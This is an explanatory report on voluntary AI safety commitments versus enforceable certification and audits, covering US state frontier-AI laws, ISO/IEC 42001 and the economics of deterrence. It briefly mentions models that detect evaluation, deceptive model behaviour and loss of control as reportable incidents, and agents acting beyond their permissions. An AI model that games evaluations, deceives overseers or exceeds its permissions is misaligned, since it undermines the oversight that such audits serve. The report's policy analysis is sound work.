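# Voluntary AI safety commitments and enforceable certification compared

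## What the two approaches are and how to tell them apart

Voluntary AI safety commitments are promises that AI developers write, apply and assess themselves. Under enforceable certification, an outside body checks whether a product or company meets stated requirements, and a public authority can act against anyone who falls short. Aircraft and many medical devices are governed this way. The two approaches are competing ways to hold accountable frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for such models at more than 10^26 computing operations in training (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The voluntary commitments came first, in 2023, and state legislatures began to turn some of them into legal duties in 2025.

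### What the developers promised

In July 2023 seven companies made commitments on AI to the Biden administration. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The companies would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, and reward people who report flaws. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves, by limiting access to staff whose jobs require it. They would also make AI-generated sound and images recognisable, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate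 change.

Two clauses limited the commitments. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

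Fortune (2023) reported that some of the voluntary commitments called for third-party oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Slaughter and May relayed a related doubt that the companies already red-teamed their models and the pledge did not specify what the testing would involve or who would do it.

Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the text in AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI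 Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had signed by February 2025. The Seoul text is much softer on outside scrutiny. A signatory promises to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to the framework, so it could keep that promise by explaining that none do.

The frameworks share a basic design. A developer picks out dangerous capabilities, such as expert help with building a biological weapon, and decides what level of capability would be alarming. It tests new models against that level. If a model reaches it, the developer applies stronger safeguards or holds the model back. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, names the best-known examples: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Rost grants that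 these companies have invested more in safety than any law required, but objects that the same company defines what safety means, measures itself against that definition and interprets the result.

### The vocabulary of checking

Car maintenance at a taxi firm can illustrate the terms. Suppose the firm publishes a maintenance policy and its own manager decides whether the drivers keep to it. This is a voluntary framework, and the firm can rewrite it at any time. If a mechanic from another company looks over the cars, that is an external assessment, whether or not the law requires it. It becomes an audit when the mechanic compares the service records with the manufacturer's schedule and reports the findings. Certification settles whether a car may go on the road, which an audit report need not do. A testing station formally states that the car meets the requirements, or refuses to. Accreditation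 is the recognition that a station is competent and independent enough to run the tests. Enforcement is a consequence the firm has no power to waive, such as a fine for driving without a certificate.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, separates checks by the maker (first party), by someone with a user's interest in the product (second party), and by someone independent of the maker with no such interest (third party). Under a note in the standard, a check by a hired consultant still counts as the company's own if the company controls the work. Testing by an outside firm would therefore not be third-party assessment if the AI developer controlled the firm's methods and findings.

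The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements, and accreditation as formal recognition that the certification body itself works to international standards. ISO does not issue certificates, and accreditation is not compulsory, so a certificate can come from a body that nobody has vetted. Accreditation bodies hold that a company cannot certify itself. Their former world association, the IAF, stated this view in the title of *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017).

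The term "conformity assessment" often causes confusion. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it covers any demonstration that requirements are met, including the maker's own. In European Union law, it is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Either the maker or a notified body (an assessor designated by a member state) carries it out. Rost notes that under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems largely assess themselves, and only biometric identification requires a notified body. A company can therefore be legally required to pass an assessment that it carries out itself.

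### Two questions inside one

The distinction between "voluntary" and "certified" mixes two separate questions, who assesses the developer and whether a breach has consequences that the developer does not control. Both matter for accountability, which Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, says requires information about what the company did, a forum in which it must justify itself, and a body that can impose consequences. Outside assessment mainly supplies the information, and enforcement supplies the consequences. If there is an assessor but no enforcement, the public may learn of a failure that nobody can make the company correct. An authority that can impose penalties but has no assessor must rely on what the company discloses, what its employees report, or what visibly goes wrong.

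Rost rates voluntary commitments as "failing" on accountability, though he acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgment. His claim that self-reporting is the only mechanism is a little too strong, since the same paper describes a UK government institute that has tested some models before release. However, developers can withdraw the institute's access at any time.

Crossing the two questions gives four combinations, and AI has an example of each.

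| | Nobody else can impose a consequence | Somebody else can impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer assesses itself** | The Seoul commitments of 2024 | California's SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
| **An outside body assesses the developer** | A voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The annual audits that Illinois requires from 2028 |

California's law makes a developer's safety promises enforceable without requiring an outsider to check them. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten matters, including risk thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of third parties. If the developer breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The legislature reasoned that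 the major developers had already made such frameworks standard practice, but that not all reported consistently enough to protect the public.

The developer still writes its own framework, though, and may change it as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer that promises little therefore has few commitments it could violate. Earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the final law left them out.

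ISO/IEC 42001, the reverse case, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes through which an organisation handles AI risk. Anthropic (2025) announced an accredited certificate in January 2025, and CEPA, a policy institute, counts OpenAI, Microsoft, Google Cloud, IBM and Amazon's cloud business AWS among the other holders. Auditors do check holders, and more than once. AWS, for example, reported that it passed a follow-up audit in November 2025, a year after its first certificate. Certification bodies can themselves be accredited. BSI (2026), one such body, announced that American, British and Dutch accreditors had recognised it to certify against the standard.

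In CEPA's reading, such a certificate confirms only that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks. It doesn't guarantee that the company's model is accurate or safe from misuse. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", so two holders may run quite different ones. A developer that lost its certificate would not be fined, but it might lose customers, and ISO points out that some industries make certification a contractual requirement. The table's two columns are therefore less distinct than they appear, because losing a certificate would lose a developer more business if more buyers insisted on one.

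Illinois combines an outside auditor with a legal penalty. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to have the audit done counts as a violation. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a step from transparency to verification.

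Even this is an audit, not a certification. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". Under the audit clause, the auditor has no certificate to refuse or withdraw, and the lead auditor's signature certifies the results of the audit, not the model. Full certification would be closer to what *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, calls mandatory pre-release certification, which is in effect a licence. Several organisations, including OpenAI, recommended this to the agency for the most capable models. Others objected that licensing would build a "regulatory moat" around large companies by making it harder for newcomers to enter the market. NTIA thought certifying all AI systems would be impractical and left open how to balance these arguments for high-risk models.

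### Three properties that make a fair test

Asking directly whether a model is safe is a poor test of either approach. Rost points out that evaluations can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot prove that a model lacks one, and that recent models can often detect when they are being evaluated. He contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can count centrifuges. A developer's audit logs, the limits on what its AI agents may do, and the custody of its cryptographic keys are easier to inspect in this way. A developer can easily make claims about all three, but an outsider needs access to verify them.

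An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a system and its operators did, kept so that others can check it later. A developer can announce that it logs everything its systems do, but readers can't tell from the announcement whether the log leaves out some kinds of action or whether an administrator can delete entries. To find out, an inspector needs the log itself and preferably a second record from another source to compare it with.

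The limits matter because an AI agent acts as well as answers: it runs programs, sends messages and uses other people's websites. Its scope is consent-bounded if it may do only what the people entitled to permit it have permitted, and only while their permission lasts. A house-sitter, for example, might be allowed to use only the kitchen, and only until Sunday. The people whose permission is needed may include the owner of a computer the agent reaches, as well as the user who assigned the task. A developer can claim these limits in a policy document, but verifying them means checking which permissions the system actually grants, then trying something outside them to see whether anything stops the agent.

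A cryptographic key is a secret number that lets its holder unlock encrypted data or sign a file so that others can confirm where it came from. Key custody covers who can use the key, how the company stores it, and how it records each use. Some banks address the same problem by requiring two managers to open a vault together. Custody also affects the other two properties, because if a company signs its logs and permissions with a key that one employee can use unobserved, that employee can forge either. To check custody, an outsider would need to see the storage, the list of people with access, and the record of use.

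Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text mentions audit logs, agent permissions or cryptographic keys by name. The closest commitment in either text is to protect unreleased model weights. A company could keep both sets of promises and still have no log that an outsider could test. The three properties are also limited, because a developer with flawless logs and well-guarded keys could still release a dangerous model.

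### The evidence that does not exist yet

As of October 2026, no frontier developer has been through a full cycle of mandatory certification. The Illinois audit duty does not begin until 2028, and the state agency's first report on how the law is working is due by January 2029. Companies have undergone repeat audits under ISO/IEC 42001, but they did so voluntarily, so nobody can yet compare a developer's logs under a voluntary commitment with the same developer's logs under mandatory inspection.

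The comparison has to rely on indirect evidence, which is strongest when types with different weaknesses agree. Theory can predict when a company would keep a promise that costs it money, given assumptions about its rivals and its chances of being caught. The text of the rules shows what inspectors may demand, but not how hard they will push for it. Technical tests show whether tampering with a log or exceeding a permission can be detected. Ratings of published commitments cover the AI developers themselves, but they measure disclosure better than conduct. Experiments in other industries can isolate the effect of an outside inspector, though results from a factory may not apply to an AI laboratory. The incidents of 2026 involve the relevant companies under real pressure, but they are few and cannot be rerun under different rules.

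## Why a company would keep or break a safety promise: the theory

A company that breaks a costly safety promise saves money unless somebody notices and penalises it. In a standard economic analysis of such choices, *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. The assumption arguably fits companies better than individual offenders, because companies employ people to calculate those costs and benefits.

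### The deterrence condition

Take a company that weighs only money. Keeping its promise costs an amount c. Let p be the chance that someone catches a breach and the company is sanctioned, F the fine, and L the business it loses as a result. A breach then costs p × (F + L) on average, and the company complies when

p × (F + L) ≥ c.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies nearly the same inequality to India's data-protection law. In its illustration, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, reputational damage is 1 billion, and the chance of a sanction is 15%. Breaking the law costs 525 million rupees on average, about five times as much as obeying it. The company would still comply if the chance of a sanction fell to 3%. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the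 fine.

That conclusion holds only where the fine is already large. Suppose an AI developer must spend $20 million to keep proper logs, limit its agents and guard its keys, and that a breach would lose it no customers. A single fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, cannot deter this developer. Even if detection were certain (p = 1), it would save $20 million and pay $1 million. If the fine were instead 3% of turnover, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would face a fine of $600 million. That would deter it once the chance of a sanction exceeded about 3.3% (20/600).

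Assessors sometimes miss breaches. If they miss a share m, p falls to p × (1 − m). The required p doubles to 6.7% if they miss half of breaches, and rises to 33% if they miss nine in ten. A very large fine can therefore deter breaches even with mediocre inspection, but a fine smaller than the cost of complying won't deter them even if assessors catch every one.

Assessors miss faults partly because they check only a sample of controls. In another example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an examined control 80% of the time. The chance of finding any given fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three annual audits. If detection always led to a sanction, even 32% would be nearly ten times the chance of detection needed for the $600 million fine to deter a breach.

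Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in their survey, *law, public enforcement of*, that false alarms also weaken deterrence. A company compares the fine it can expect if it breaks the rule with the fine it can expect if it obeys, and wrongful findings reduce the difference. If an assessor misses 20% of breaches and wrongly fails 30% of compliant companies, complying lowers the expected fine by only half of the full fine, from 80% of it to 30%.

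Making a breach unprofitable also doesn't guarantee that it won't happen, because a company may miscalculate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI agreements between countries, describes a case where a 32% chance of detection is enough to make secret cheating unprofitable. A country that cheated anyway would still go undetected about 68% of the time.

### What the condition leaves out

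A breach can cost a company more than the formula and worked example suggest. Employees may refuse to take part, resign or report the breach. Customers may leave, which the formula counts under L but the worked example set to zero. Victims may sue, although Polinsky and Shavell note that private lawsuits work best when victims know who harmed them. When they don't, society may have to rely on public investigators. Penalties for repeated violations also add up. At $1 million per violation, an authority would have to establish twenty to match the assumed cost of complying.

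The calculation also omits factors that lower the expected cost of a breach. For example, authorities often fine below the maximum. If the developer expected a fine of a tenth of the $600 million maximum, the chance of a sanction needed to deter a breach would rise from 3.3% to 33%.

The company may also influence p. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models an AI vendor that first chooses how easy its system will be to audit, and the chance that usable evidence emerges depends partly on that choice. A developer that keeps sparse logs leaves investigators less evidence. A law that punishes only proven breaches can therefore reward bad record-keeping, unless it also requires those records.

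The harm may also be larger than any fine the company could pay. Polinsky and Shavell calculate the ideal fine, when the chance of detection is fixed, by dividing the harm by that chance. A breach that does $5 billion of damage and has a one-in-ten chance of detection would call for a fine of $50 billion. To get round this problem, they suggest punishing the dangerous act without waiting for the damage. An authority can fine a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank before the tank ruptures, and the fine can be smaller because most substandard tanks never rupture. An authority could similarly fine an AI developer for gaps in a log or a carelessly stored key before they lead to harm.

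### What rivals do to the cost of compliance

The $20 million in the example covers fairly cheap promises. Keeping a promise to hold back a model costs much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If a delay cost the developer $300 million in sales, the $600 million fine would deter it from breaking the promise only if the chance of a sanction reached 50%.

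Some safety promises have openly allowed a company to weaken them in response to competitors. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) cites a footnote in version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which said that the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached, or came close to, a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards of its own. Ayobami finds the clause commercially understandable but objects to leaving such a decision to competing companies.

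*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for the same pressure. Participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's last move. A simplified game can't show how strongly the pressure acts on a real company, but the experiment suggests that a company is most likely to break a safety promise when it is behind its competitors.

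Competing firms do not always race, though. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Racing is the only stable outcome when this risk is low, but when it is high, the leading firm holds back without any government forcing it to. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

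The result supports voluntary restraint in theory, but only under two conditions. The disaster has to threaten the firms' own profits, because firms in the model don't care about anyone else's losses. Firms also have to see what their rivals are doing. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a time before deployment, restraint became harder to sustain, because a firm that cheated could build a bigger lead before its rival reacted. Outside checks could therefore help developers keep even a purely voluntary bargain.

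### Why buyers cannot pay for safety they cannot see

Lost business can make up for small fines only if customers can recognise carelessness. With a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of a sanction, the developer in the example would comply if exposure also cost it $199 million in sales, only about 1% of its turnover.

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000, a bad one (a "lemon") is worth $4,000, and half the cars are good. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the cars left on sale are mostly lemons, and offers fall further. A developer that spends heavily on safety is in the same position as the owner of a good car. If buyers can't verify the spending, they won't pay extra for it, and a careless competitor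 can charge the same price with lower costs.

Sellers can try to show their quality by sending a signal. Michael Spence showed that a signal is informative when sending it is a greater burden for a poor performer than for a good one. In his example, employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability if less able students find it harder to earn. A published safety policy is a poor signal because a careless company can write one as easily as a careful one. Letting an inspector read the company's logs is a better signal, since a company with something to hide has more to lose.

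A certificate can also work as a signal, provided that some applicants fail, because one that every applicant received would not help buyers. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports a user study that simulated a lemon market for AI systems. Unfavourable labels in the study always identified bad systems, though favourable ones could be wrong. The paper argues that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if the unfavourable labels are reliable.

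*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that self-regulation in general has two stable outcomes. Companies may all govern themselves well if customers can compare them. Otherwise they may all do it badly, and no company gains by being the first to improve. In the book's view, the purpose of a statute is to remove the bad outcome.

Even with better information, buyers would pay mainly to protect themselves, which would give companies less reason to protect anyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many of AI's potential harms fall on third parties. A business customer may want a coding agent that never damages the customer's files, but care much less about whether the agent breaks into a stranger's server.

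### Who pays the assessor

An outside assessor can tell buyers and authorities what they cannot see for themselves, but its need for income can compromise its independence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an auditor's independence by who controls it. Self-review ranks lowest. A second team in the same reporting line and a separate organisation paid by the audited company rank higher. An auditor ranks highest if someone other than the audited company appoints and pays it, and it has enforceable rights of access. According to the paper, the audited company pays for most third-party audits of algorithms.

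The deterrence condition applies to these auditors too. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years, so an unfavourable report puts $10 million at risk. If exposure of a dishonest report would cost the auditor $50 million in penalties and lost clients, an auditor who thinks only of money will overlook breaches whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. Overlooked breaches raise m in the developer's calculation. Field experiments on paid auditors in other industries can test whether auditors behave this way.

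Illinois forbids auditing fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the developer still chooses which auditor to hire next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends adopting further protections from established kinds of auditing: public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and client, limits on selling the client other services, and disclosure of financial ties. It also notes that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that would need auditing, so changing who pays the fee would not remove every conflict.

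Even a financially independent assessor can share the developer's blind spots. *Who Audits Whom* raises this problem for AI systems that audit other AI systems built on the same underlying model. Suppose the developer's checks and the auditor's checks each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are unrelated, 4% of faults escape both. If they miss the same faults, 20% escape, as many as would without the audit.

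### The case for voluntary frameworks

The comparison depends on expertise as well as incentives, because someone has to know what to require. Ayobami, who wants binding rules, concedes that developers are better placed than regulators to evaluate their models and safeguards, and that regulators would have to rely on that expertise. A company can also rewrite its policy within weeks of discovering a new danger, while a legislature may take years.

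Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, adds that premature rules can do damage. His example is the US law requiring environmental reviews, some of which have taken more than four or five years and held up clean-energy projects. Trying a practice voluntarily first shows whether it works. He says aviation followed this route, with airlines adopting standards through industry associations and those standards later forming the basis of federal regulation.

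Published promises can have legal effects even before that happens. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and Wildeford notes that courts often look at what similar companies do. So if most developers have voluntarily adopted a safeguard, skipping it may count against a developer. A company that publicly claims a safeguard it doesn't have may also face action under laws against deceptive business practices. But because those laws apply to what a company has said, cautious lawyers have a reason to make the promise vague.

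*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models in use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. It finds that self-regulation has a comparative advantage only in keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. Self-regulation works less well for formal attestations about AI systems, because these are meaningless without a trusted outside verifier.

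*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a prize. Safe development is slower and costs more, while unsafe development risks a disaster that wipes out the risk-taker's gains. If working unsafely makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the model's formulas give three ranges of disaster risk. Above about 78%, developers settle on safety by themselves. Below about 33%, taking the risk leaves them better off collectively, so punishing all unsafe work does harm. The middle range is the only one where developers choose risk even though they would all do better with safety.

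A regulator would struggle to know which range applies. Han and colleagues therefore model a scheme that lets developers decide whether to commit to safety and punishes only those who make that commitment and then break it. In their simulations, this improves safety in the middle range without suppressing useful risk-taking in the low range.

These commitments are voluntary only in that developers choose whether to make them. If a developer breaks one, another developer or an outside institution slows it down. The model assumes that breaches are visible and counts only the developers' own gains and losses. If it also counted the harm a disaster would do to the public, the range in which risk-taking is acceptable would shrink. The model gives much stronger support for letting companies choose their promises than for letting them decide whether they have kept them.

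### The case against certification, and the replies

Critics of certification worry first that standards become outdated. A rule written for one generation of models may be useless for the next, and companies may keep following it just to stay certified. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) offers a partial answer by separating how specific a requirement should be from who should specify it. A statute could require tamper-resistant logs and leave the technical details to a body that can revise them more quickly. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) explains that EU product-safety laws have worked in a similar way since the 1980s, stating the aim and relying on standards for the technical specifications.

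Banking offers another compromise. Before the 2008 crisis, Ayobami writes, American banks designed the economic scenarios used to test their own finances. After a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve set standard scenarios, but banks could still apply their expertise by using their own models to calculate the effects. A similar rule for AI could specify which dangerous capabilities developers must test for while leaving them some freedom in how they test.

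Box-ticking is harder to prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it "compliance theatre", in which companies pass audits while the harm continues, and recommends judging outcomes instead of procedures. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that outcome-based rules become less strict once a regulator issues guidance, because following the guidance often limits a company's responsibility when things go wrong. Compliance then becomes a matter of following procedures again. Direct tests, such as trying to delete a log entry, are harder to reduce to box-ticking than paperwork is.

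Regulated industries also tend to bend regulation to their own benefit, a problem known as capture, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971. Small companies often can't afford the lobbyists and compliance departments that large ones can. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study by Frey and Presidente, which found that the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% and burdened smaller firms disproportionately. The GDPR is not a certification scheme, and the figure leaves out any benefit to the public, but the mechanism would be similar: a fixed compliance cost weighs more on a company with less revenue.

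Exempting small companies, as California's revenue threshold does, answers much of this concern, but the largest companies can still shape the rules that apply to them. Regulatory capture is still a poor argument for voluntary frameworks, because under a voluntary framework each company writes its own rules.

### Self-regulation with a threat behind it

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes that regulators combine trust with the threat of punishment. A regulator starts with persuasion and lets companies largely regulate themselves. If a company fails to cooperate, the regulator moves up a pyramid of sanctions, from warnings to fines and eventually to the loss of a licence. If the company reforms, the regulator can ease off. Most cases should end near the bottom of the pyramid, because companies know that the regulator can impose harsher sanctions. Braithwaite also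 wrote that self-regulation "has a formidable history of industry abuse of this privilege" (quoted in *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy*, 2019).

This approach would keep much of the appeal of voluntary frameworks, because developers could write the first version of their rules and revise them as they learned. The regulator would need enough information to recognise a breach and sanctions strong enough to deter one. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists possible powers for an AI authority that would fit such a pyramid. They include publicly announcing cases, imposing civil penalties and excluding developers from the market, as well as requesting information, inspecting sites and requiring audits.

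Regulators also need companies to report their own breaches. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* quotes an enforcement policy under which the regulator takes self-reporting and cooperation into account when deciding how to respond. The reduced fine for self-reporting should be lower than the expected cost of hiding a breach but higher than the cost of complying. With a $600 million fine and a 10% chance of a sanction, hiding a breach costs $60 million on average. A $30 million fine for companies that report themselves is cheaper than hiding the breach, and it still exceeds the $20 million cost of complying. If the regulator cut the fine to $10 million, the developer's cheapest option would be to break the rule and then report itself.

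Escalation also depends on there being a next time. A regulator can respond to a gap in a log or an overly broad permission with a warning, then fine the company later. Wildeford contrasts ordinary industrial accidents with the worst AI risks. The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam-safety law, whereas a large enough AI disaster might leave no opportunity to write a better rule. The regulator would need the power to refuse permission in advance for a release that nobody could undo.

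## Who checks AI developers, and with what powers

California, New York and Illinois, the three American states with frontier AI laws, rely mainly on fines. None of them lets regulators block a dangerous release in advance or requires a model to pass an audit before release. In the European Union, an assessor can keep a product off the market by refusing it a certificate, but that power covers some biometric systems and regulated products such as many medical devices. The general-purpose models that frontier developers train fall under separate EU rules, which the European Commission enforces itself. Other schemes for outside scrutiny, including an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, have no legal force.

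### California: enforceable promises and optional auditors

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The law makes a large developer's own safety framework legally binding but does not appoint anyone to look for violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Of the terms in the deterrence condition, the legislature set the maximum fine but left the chance of detection largely to luck.

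The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but that waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by generating evidence. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims.

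These two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Officials may investigate a claim that concerns them, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections that would alert them to problems. The Carnegie report also accepts that California needs a stronger system for evaluating and assessing AI.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Mondaq (2026) calls them the first regulatory framework of their kind in the country. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with California's AI rules to register.

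Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Applicants must demonstrate competence and describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether an auditor is free of the assessed company's control. The company may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons such as false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity.

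Under SB 813, the state accredits auditors rather than AI models. The agency must publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors, because SB 813 expressly avoids making an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California.

An audit may help a developer in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause doesn't mention the audit's findings, so an unfavourable report might hurt a company in the same lawsuit, especially if the company hadn't fixed the faults.

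AB 1405 regulates the auditors more closely. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting a "covered" audit, meaning one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor gives its report to the company, and members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General. Mondaq adds that auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work.

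The legislature weakened one of AB 1405's independence rules before passing the bill. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit, but the digest contains no waiting period afterwards. An auditor hoping for a job at an AI company may therefore have a reason to be lenient. The bill does restrict moves in the other direction, since a former employee who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit can't be assigned to it within a year.

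There are few suitable experts, so such moves are likely. Since working on the Carnegie report, for example, contributors have moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. Mondaq gives two dates for the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027, both well before the statutory deadline of 1 January 2029.

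The order also asked the agency and national experts for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures. These included placing verification organizations inside frontier companies and having them check the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The experts would also consider a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. The recommendations would not by themselves bind developers.

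### New York's template and Illinois's audit

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, subject to an amendment negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul (IAPP, *The new frontier*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the amended Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 share a core template. The law firm considers the compulsory independent audit Illinois's most notable addition. New York and California therefore impose transparency duties on developers but do not require an annual independent audit.

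In Illinois, the audits begin on 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of a company becoming a large frontier developer. National Law Review (2026) reports that the auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and assess the developer's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch mistakes and violations.

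The Act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the auditor measures them partly against promises they chose. The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk mitigation, deployment approval, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of models inside the company. But a framework can cover a subject without meeting a fixed standard on it, so developers that set themselves easy targets should find the audit easy to pass.

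Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted version and a high-level summary. It must also send both to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Readers can see the overall verdict but may not see the evidence behind it.

Between annual reports, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include unauthorised access to model weights and deceptive behaviour by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, which gives the state a source of information that the developer does not control.

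Illinois's fines look more effective at deterring skipped audits than neglected safety work. *Frontier AI Auditing* very loosely estimates that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that a more thorough one lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. A developer that skipped its first audit could be fined up to $1 million, roughly the price of a fairly thorough audit, and up to $3 million for a later violation. Skipping would be hard to hide because the developer has to publish the report. But if the audit revealed that the developer had saved $20 million by neglecting its safeguards, as in the earlier example, the same fine would recover only a fraction of the savings.

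Even so, Illinois's requirement may affect developers' behaviour well outside the state. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to comply with the strictest common standard wherever they operate. Small legal differences could complicate this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states disagree about definitions and scope, and that such details have hindered legislation before.

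### Whether a failed audit can stop a release

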